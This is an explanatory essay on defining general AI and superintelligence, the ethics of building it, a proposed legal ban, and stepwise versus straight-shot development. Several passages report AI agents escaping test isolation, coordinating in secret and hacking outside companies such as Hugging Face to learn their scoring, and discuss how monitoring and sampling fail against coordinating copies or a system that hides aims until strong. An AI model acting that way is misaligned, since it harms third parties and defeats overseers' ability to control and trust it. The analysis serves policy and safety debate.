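# Building Superintelligence or General AI: The Ethics of the Choice and the Case for a Legal Ban

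## What general AI and superintelligence are, and who is trying to build them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people on most mental tasks. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds people on nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence is hypothetical, and whether AGI exists yet depends on the definition. Several large technology companies say they aim to build superintelligence, and in September 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills that would ban attempts to build it.

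General AI (AGI) and superintelligence both contrast with narrow AI, a system for one kind of task, at which it may be far better than any person. The usual example of narrow AI is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates as superhuman at Go and competent at nothing else. The same paper describes an AGI as a single system that could win strategy games, diagnose diseases, analyse poetry and contribute to computer science. As an example of superintelligence, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes AI systems that exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The company thought it conceivable that such systems would exist within ten years.

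### Three ways to exceed people

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the term its most common definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The phrase "virtually all domains" matters most because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, as Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture critical of the book. Without that phrase, the definition would include pocket calculators. Wilks, who quotes a slightly different wording, adds that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague.

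Bostrom then distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do more than a year's worth of human thinking in an hour. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. Companies and research communities are weak versions of it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, and Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between people and other animals.

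Speed and numbers make it harder to distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Software is easy to copy, so a developer with one AGI could run a great many of them, and perhaps run them fast, without making any single copy more intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) addresses this by setting a high threshold, defining a system as superintelligent only if it exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. A system that could outperform every individual person but not those collectives would not qualify.

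### What counts as general

Definitions of AGI vary more widely. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, traces one to the field of international security in 1997. It describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents reported by the news site The Information and discussed in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026). Brock objects that a firm can earn that much from a product nobody would call a mind. *From AGI to ASI* defines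 AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Its reasoning implies that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things, since current models already surpass people in many respects.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. They graded systems by performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how many kinds of task they do), with autonomy as a separate axis. They hoped the scale would provide a common language, as the levels of autonomous driving do for cars.

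| Level | Performance the system must reach |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version, and a general system reaches a level when it meets the threshold across most tasks. "Competent AGI" therefore corresponds roughly to what most people mean by AGI, and the general version of level 5 to superintelligence. The scale and its placements of systems are now three years old. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that the systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI" on this scale.

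Later authors found the scale useful but imprecise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it treats generality as a yes-or-no matter and, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, proposed five degrees of breadth instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines how well each definition of AGI could settle a claim that someone has built one. It credits the levels with making generality explicit, but faults them because the percentiles need further specification and there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Ratings differ even on AlphaGo, the easiest case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list it as a virtuoso, one level below the superhuman rating it receives in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*.

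The definition with the most political weight comes from campaigners. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among its first signatories. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The Statement's own preamble, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Zvi), is stricter and refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on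 *essentially all* cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so lawmakers would have to choose between them.

### Alignment, training compute and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, gives social media feeds as a familiar example of failed alignment, because their algorithms serve a user's short-term wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what that user wants over the long term. Developers usually pair alignment with control, or containment, which means being able to restrain a system whatever its goals are. Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that a system that keeps improving itself would need both, constantly and forever. He says he has met nobody with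 a reassuring answer to how that could work.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs fit the data better. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so the total is a rough measure of the scale of the effort. People write it as a power of ten, so ten trillion trillion operations is 10^25. Altman has claimed, in a passage quoted by Brock, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by the same amount. Compute also appeals to regulators because they can detect it through the chips and electricity it requires, and OpenAI proposed in 2023 that an international authority might track both.

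Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The hope, or the worry, is that this would speed up progress. Altman observes that the rate of progress would be very different if AI allowed a decade of research in a year, or in a month. He called the June 2025 state of the process "a larval version", since people were using AI tools to build better AI and no system was rewriting its own code unaided. AI's role in research has grown since then. Fortune (2026) reported in September that experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, and that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now handle much of that work. OpenAI stressed that people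 still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

### Who says they are building it

OpenAI's stated mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. But its leaders were already writing about superintelligence by May 2023, when Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They favored building it because they expected it to lead to a much better world and thought that stopping it would be difficult and risky. Altman made the change of target explicit in January 2025, writing in a post quoted by TIME that the company was beginning to turn its aim beyond AGI "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". By June of that year, he was describing OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else.

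Sutskever had left OpenAI by then. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and the investor Daniel Gross (Constellation Research, *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, 2024). The company describes itself as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product.

Meta followed on 30 July 2025 with *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He writes that superintelligence is "now in sight" and that Meta wants to bring everyone a personal one to help them reach their own goals. He contrasts this with others in the industry who, he says, would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work while humanity lives on a dole of its output. Zuckerberg never defines superintelligence, and his examples of what it would help people do (be a better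 friend, have adventures, grow as a person) could describe a very good assistant as well as an intellect beyond all human ability.

Microsoft came last, partly because its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and, Fortune (2025) reported, had capped the amount of computation it could use to train a model. On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team and a qualified aim, "humanist superintelligence". He uses the ordinary definitions, on which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it, but the systems he describes tend towards a specific domain, have limited autonomy and remain under human control. His main example is a diagnostic system that Microsoft says solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s published case challenges, compared with at most about 20% for human doctors. By Bostrom's definition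 a "medical superintelligence" is narrow AI, however good it becomes. Suleyman more or less concedes this when he argues that domain-specific systems pose less severe problems of alignment and containment. Two of these four developers, Microsoft and Meta, therefore use "superintelligence" for systems that many opponents of superintelligence might accept, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a company is building.

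OpenAI has since qualified its aim. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Altman calling superintelligence "hugely positive". On 30 November he and Brockman published a proposal to limit how far it should surpass people. OpenAI now argues that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The company would let the limits rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and it would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold of capability. It said it would prefer not to build superintelligence at all if doing so meant giving up human control of the future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In his own post, which NDTV Profit's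 *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints, Altman conceded that this was "not a natural position" for him. OpenAI has not renounced superintelligence, and it considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI while limiting how far that AI surpasses people.

A limit on a gap needs a ruler. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it describes as its closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th piece of text that in fact came next, then over *N* pieces

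perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better.

Brock's essay, from two days later, argues against any such measure. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, for whom an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be ranked and also added, so that one amount is made up of others. Length meets this test, but IQ does not, because it locates a person relative to the average of a group, and someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where the step from topaz to corundum roughly doubles the hardness and the next step, to diamond, roughly quadruples it. This objection does not affect the definitions of superintelligence,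 since "outperforms all humans at most tasks" requires only a ranking on each task. It applies more directly to OpenAI's proposal. Perplexity can be measured, but nobody has shown that equal steps in it are equal steps in ability, or how far from the human level on its scale a system could be and still be safe.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) judges current models to be superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, claiming advances in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. High scores on hard tests have been a poor guide to how well AI can do whole jobs. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI tried AI agents on real commissioned projects in fields such as architecture and video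 game development, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them. That figure is a year old and predates Astra, and the Center saw steady improvement even then. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and in September it paused training and evaluation of the strongest ones to work on safety and security. Researchers have not agreed that AGI has arrived, and they use so many definitions that they could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it has.

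Developers are therefore aiming beyond AGI, whose threshold nobody can locate exactly, at superintelligence, which they define in different ways. This raises the questions of whether aiming at superintelligence is morally different from aiming at AGI, and whether it should be lawful.

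## Whether superintelligence is a different moral case from general AI

A person can oppose superintelligence without opposing AI. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness, and superintelligence "something else entirely". He runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, and he defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Because this definition already includes loss of control, it makes superintelligence worse than controllable AI by definition. It is harder to start from the neutral definition, which mentions only ability, and show that loss of control comes with it.

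On the neutral definition, the argument for a moral difference runs as follows.

1. People can check and correct a system they understand, and they lose that ability as the system outstrips them.
2. They could not undo the loss.
3. The loss would fall on everyone.
4. None of this holds to the same degree for AI at or below human level.

So building superintelligence needs a justification that building AGI does not.

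The conclusion is fairly modest, since someone might still justify building superintelligence, and AGI might need a justification of its own. The argument relies on an unstated moral principle that a risk of permanent and universal loss needs more justification than a risk of local or repairable loss. Most people already expect a stronger justification for a nuclear power station than for a bakery, so they accept something like this principle, and the disagreement is about the stated premises.

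### Can people check what they do not understand?

Developers check a model by testing it before release and by reading its answers and the reasoning it writes out before answering. They can also look inside it for patterns that correspond to particular ideas or plans. When they find a fault, they retrain or withdraw the model. These methods work only if someone can tell a good answer from a bad one, or honest reasoning from misleading reasoning.

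People can still check some of the work of a system cleverer than they are, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation that took years to find, and a simple program can verify every line of a formal proof that no mathematician could have written. But the only real test of advice on how to run an economy or plan ten years of research is to follow it and wait. The first premise therefore becomes true of some tasks well before others.

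Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks loss of control is inevitable. It is a weaker answer to the worry that understanding will fall behind, because seeing inside a model and noticing that something looks wrong are both forms of understanding. If AI does the checking, people still need some way to check that they can trust it.

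The trend so far supports the premise. OpenAI's models have become harder to monitor as they improve, and the company wants monitorability to be the main test for passing the first threshold of its proposed cap. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market flotation that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of the company's work.

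An accidental test also took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI traced the break-in to stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers. METR, which published an investigation on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

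OpenAI lost track of these agents because their isolation failed and nobody at the company noticed in time, not because they were too clever to follow. This weakens the obvious inference that people who lose track of systems they broadly understand will do worse with systems they do not. Afterwards, investigators could count the agents, read their messages to one another and work out the attack's purpose, and OpenAI contained them. People could still check and correct these systems, although they did so late and after another company had been harmed.

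The other break-ins of 2026 look similar. KTVU lists three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during a test in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Meta's Muse reached the internet through a misconfiguration. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. Lax security explains these cases better than superior intellect does, so they are only weak evidence that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But they are strong evidence against assuming that AI short of superintelligence stays contained, which matters for the comparison in the fourth premise.

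### How permanent and how wide the loss would be

Whether people could undo the loss depends on what they lose. Extinction is permanent. People who lost control of their future to a system that plans better than they do would get it back only if the system allowed it, because it could foresee attempts to switch it off and could copy itself elsewhere. An aligned superintelligence might well hand control back on request, but people would have limited control if they kept it only with the permission of something stronger. Loss of economic role is the weakest case for the second premise, because governments could tax, redistribute or reserve work for people, at least while people still ran them.

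Human-level AI can have permanent effects too. If thieves copy a model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work) and publish them, nobody can undo the release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters partly to make such theft harder. But people could hope to outthink a stolen human-level model, and they could recover from much of what it did.

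Miotti argues that superintelligence could overpower governments and their security institutions, so a system built anywhere threatens every nation. This is plausible for a system that nobody controls. If a superintelligence obeyed its makers, they would gain enormously while everyone else lost control, which is also worrying. Carbon emissions affect everyone too, so reach alone does not set superintelligence apart. A loss that reaches everyone and that nobody can repair is unusual. Whether anyone may impose that risk without consent is a separate question.

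### Does the gradual growth of capability erase the line?

All three main objections are to the comparison with AGI. The oldest is that capability grows gradually, so there is no point at which a new moral duty could begin. On this view, developers release a slightly better model every few months, and no single release turns a safe system into an unsafe one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, also covers "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen points out in Reason that the sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would ban AI that people already use.

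The standard reply is that a vague boundary can mark a real difference. No particular minute separates day from night. Legislators set an age of majority because children and adults differ, even though nobody matures on a particular birthday. Taken to its full extent, the objection would imply that a pocket calculator and a superintelligence raise the same moral questions, since a chain of small steps connects them too.

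Small steps in ability can also produce a large change in who prevails. Chess has a formula for this. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is *D* points weaker than an opponent can expect an average score per game of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With no gap the expected score is 0.5. At 200 points it falls to 0.24, at 400 to 0.09 and at 800 to 0.01. No single rating point matters much, yet over 800 of them an even contest becomes a hopeless one. People facing a superintelligence would have more to work with than chess pieces, and nobody has rated the players, so the numbers are only an illustration. They do show that a smooth rise in capability is no evidence of a smooth rise in risk.

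Only the practical part of the objection remains. Any exact threshold will be partly arbitrary, and Schlangen reasonably objects to one that covers existing systems. But these problems concern where legislators should draw the line, and they don't remove the moral difference between superintelligence and general AI.

### Is AGI the real decision?

The second objection is that AGI would lead to superintelligence so quickly that nobody could decide separately whether to build superintelligence. It builds on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

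I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is already superhuman, so it does not by itself show that a human-level system would set one off. Copying supplies the missing step, because a company with one AGI could put a hundred thousand copies of it to work on AI research.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He regards a system with only one or two of these as a tool that people can control. He thinks a system with all three could replace people across the board and would probably soon lead to superintelligence. His limit therefore falls at autonomous AGI, earlier than the point at which most bans on superintelligence would apply.

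How long the step would take is partly a question of fact, and the evidence has changed quickly. In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". It then let METR, an outside organization, spend eleven weeks with its internal data and interview about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

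The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number, and the answer depends on which models it includes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's headline figure, which includes models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate was lower because it did not include the newest of these models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds a rival interpretation by the philosopher Toby Ord.

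| Speed-up since October 2025 | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | The Indian Express |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's figure in its technical card for Haiku 5.5 | Infobae |
| 1.4 times | The index with every developer's models in it | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.4 times | Ord's reading, which treats the Mythos model as a one-off jump from a much bigger training run | Rodriguez |
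| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Range across METR's alternative analyses | Bot Mutiny |

Every figure is above one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Anthropic's own R&D Automation Index also suggests that AI is contributing more. The share of the company's AI research that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In informal polls, employees estimated that they are about twelve times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI, but Infobae reports that METR considers such polls very weak evidence. If the employees are even roughly right, most of their individual productivity gain does not carry over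 to the company's overall progress.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders cannot check the remaining evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding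 up the research, and thinks that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

Anthropic's August finding has not lasted. Its early-warning threshold requires two years of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. METR calculated from the private version of the August report that the speed-up was already 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model,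 Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

A doubling of pace is still some way from Good's explosion. Let *S* be the level of AI software, and suppose that better software speeds up the research that improves it:

d*S*/d*t* = *a* · *S*^*r*.

Here *a* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly the improvement feeds back. The proportional growth rate is *a* · *S*^(*r*−1). If *r* is below 1, growth slows as *S* rises, because each advance hinders the next more than it helps. If *r* equals 1, growth is steady. If *r* is above 1, growth accelerates until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. A one-off doubling fits all three cases, since AI tools that suddenly became useful would raise *a* regardless of *r*. To detect an explosion, researchers would need to see the growth rate keep rising, and the data so far show one bend in the line, around October 2025. Parker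 Whitfill and Tom Cunningham also considered whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself in a July note for METR.

If it is, the time could be short. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Even if the halving never stopped, the total would be only two years. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in that view.

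The objection has evidence behind it, and it would be rash to plan on a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. But it does not show that the two are morally alike. If building AGI is grave because it leads to superintelligence, the gravity comes from superintelligence, and the objection relies on the difference it was meant to deny. It does change when the decision has to be made. Someone also still has to put the AGI to work on AI research and supply the computing power. Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which makes sense only if companies can build very capable AI and decline to let it run its own development. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, so people still choose the pace. They may choose too late, though, since Anthropic has admitted that it has previously failed to identify a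 significant acceleration until after it happened.

### Is AGI dangerous enough already?

The third objection is that the argument treats AGI too leniently. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gives an unusual version, in which the danger comes from general intelligence itself. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria for about three billion, without anything like general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and already faces threats it created. Klotz suggests that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it, so that even a perfectly aligned AGI would inherit this danger.

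Klotz's comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets horseshoe crabs, a group of related genera, against a single species. Primates would be a fairer match. Humans are also the only known species with human-level general intelligence, and they have not gone extinct. Klotz makes a reasonable case for caution about AGI but gives no reason to think it is as dangerous as superintelligence. The argument for a moral difference requires only that superintelligence be more dangerous. Police forces, courts and rival states mostly restrain the billions of human-level intelligences that already exist, some of them malicious, but nobody has experience restraining something far more intelligent.

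A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that the first AGI may already be superhuman at many things, as *From AGI to ASI* implies. If those include hacking and persuasion, it could escape human control even if it were mediocre at other tasks. Almost nothing that anyone is going to build would then count as "AI at or below human level", so the fourth premise would rest on a comparison with a purely hypothetical system.

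### Three test cases

The first premise has to be about whether people can check and stop what a system does, because the argument does not apply to a system just because it has superhuman ability or works in a way people cannot understand. A model might predict how proteins fold far better than any biochemist, using calculations nobody can follow from start to finish. But a laboratory can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction, and people can ignore the model whenever they like. Its mistakes waste time and money. The worst realistic danger is that a person uses it to help design something toxic, and in that case the problem is the person, not the model.

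A million fast copies of a human-level system are harder to classify. No copy is cleverer than its supervisor, so the copies literally fall under "AI at or below human level" and need no special justification. But if each copy worked ten times as fast as a person and never stopped, together they would do the work of nearly 44 million full-time employees, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. Even if a supervisor could review work in a hundredth of the time a person would need to produce it, checking everything would take about 438,000 supervisors.

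Sampling would help. If one action in a thousand were harmful, a random sample of 5,000 actions would miss every harmful one with probability 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. Copies of one system also probably share faults, so finding a fault in one is evidence about the others. But sampling detects harm without preventing it, and it works badly against copies that coordinate to hide what they are doing. The Hugging Face agents managed an unauthorised message board with about 1,200 members. For practical purposes, the million copies are a superintelligence, of the kinds Bostrom calls speed and collective, and the argument applies to them. That means judging a system by what all its copies do together, which a law based only on each model's intelligence would not do.

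The last case is a system that exceeds people on nearly every mental task but cannot act on its own. Bostrom calls such a system an oracle, because it only answers questions. It has two of Aguirre's three properties, so Aguirre would count it as a tool. People take every action and can refuse to follow its advice. This works well when they can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof. Otherwise they have to decide whether to trust it, and a government that followed its economic advice for ten years because the advice had always worked would have given up much of its control, even though the oracle never acted. The restriction is also easy to remove, because autonomy depends on how people set a model up as well as on the model itself. A short program that fed the oracle's answers back to it as new questions, with access to email and a bank account, would make it an agent. Whoever builds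 the oracle has therefore done nearly all the work of building the dangerous version, and it stays safe only as long as no one with a copy turns it into an agent.

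## Whether to aim straight at superintelligence or go by steps

A developer that has decided to build superintelligence can work up to it in steps or aim straight at it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded his own company in June 2024 with the aim of skipping the intermediate models.

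The founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) expect their focus on a single product to spare them the distraction of product cycles and to insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. They don't quite promise to release nothing before superintelligence, but having only one product implies it. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says explicitly that SSI plans to release no products until it has built superintelligence. The founders still intend to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

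Altman defended the stepwise route in February 2023 in the OpenAI essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He argued that weaker systems would give people and institutions time to adapt, and that developers would face fewer situations where they had only one chance to get things right. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed this pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*, the company started with approved testers in its Daybreak programme and planned a version with extra guardrails for paying ChatGPT users. It also expanded subsidised access to Daybreak for utilities, local governments and financial institutions, which gives likely targets of AI-assisted hacking some time to prepare.

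### The case for a straight shot

A company that sells models has to consider customers, launch dates and competitors' test scores when it decides whether a model is safe. Sutskever calls this the "rat race" and says it forces difficult trade-offs on everyone in it. A laboratory that sells nothing has no customers to lose if it spends another year on a problem.

Companies do not always give in to this pressure. On 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. This is only one case, and OpenAI also had political reasons for caution, since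 AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day.

SSI has no customers, but it still has to answer to investors. Meta offered to buy the company while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever refused, and his co-founder Daniel Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, SSI faces commercial pressure without the customer feedback that usually comes with it.

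The other argument for a straight shot is that releases help rivals. A competitor can study a released model or train its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. In *AI #193*, thezvi describes Astra as the new favourite target for fraudulent distillation. Even a release that gives away no methods would show competitors, as Sutskever puts it, "that something different is possible, and that is information".

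How much this matters depends on which developer stops releasing models. If the leading one did, its rivals would lose their best source of hints, but if a smaller one does, they can still study everyone else's products. Even without a product to study, competitors can infer from a company's $32 billion valuation that investors expect its unusual approach to work.

### What weaker systems can teach

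The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the main argument for going by steps to Ilya Sutskever in a November 2025 interview (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*). Patel said he could not think of another engineering discipline in which people made the product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

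Whether this carries over to superintelligence depends on whether the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Suppose that a line of models has one serious fault. Let *s* be the probability that the fault appears only at the level of superintelligence, and *q* the chance that any one release exposes it if it can appear earlier. After *n* releases, the chance that the fault is still hidden is

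*H* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If every serious fault can appear early (*s* = 0) and *q* is 0.3, the chance of a hidden fault falls from 70% after one release to about 6% after eight. If half of serious faults appear only in a superintelligence (*s* = 0.5), it falls from 85% to 53%. If all of them do (*s* = 1), the earlier releases reveal none of them. These numbers are invented, and real releases are not independent trials, but the formula separates two disagreements that are easy to confuse. More testing would address the concern that testing is careless, which is about *q*, but no amount of experience with weaker systems would address the concern that a superintelligence would fail in new ways, which is about *s*.

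There is good reason to expect *s* to be well above zero, because a system that would seize control only if it could succeed would not try while it was weak. Its good record would therefore be misleading. But the break-ins of 2026 show that at least some dangerous behaviour appears early. A developer that ignored such warnings would be no worse off than one that never had the chance to see them, except that it would have less excuse.

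The Hugging Face attack complicates the case for going by steps, because the agents responsible were running in a test, not being used by customers. Developers can evidently learn from failures without releasing anything. This failure became public because the victim was another company. A laboratory that never released a model might have twenty smaller failures and learn from some of them without anyone outside finding out.

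SSI would be hard for outsiders to monitor. According to JNS, its website held little more than a 223-word mission statement. The company discouraged its staff of about twenty from mentioning it on LinkedIn, and candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering the office. Secrecy protects research from theft as well as criticism. But a company could take the straight shot without this much secrecy, since it could release nothing and still let outside inspectors work in its offices. The objection about scrutiny therefore applies more to how SSI operates than to its plan.

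Developers will find it harder to give society time to adapt if they keep their systems private. Courts, schools and employers learn how to handle AI largely by dealing with it, and going straight to superintelligence would give them only one system to deal with, unlike any they had seen. Releasing systems in steps would give them more time, but how much that helps depends on whether they use the time and whether the releases shorten it by speeding up the race.

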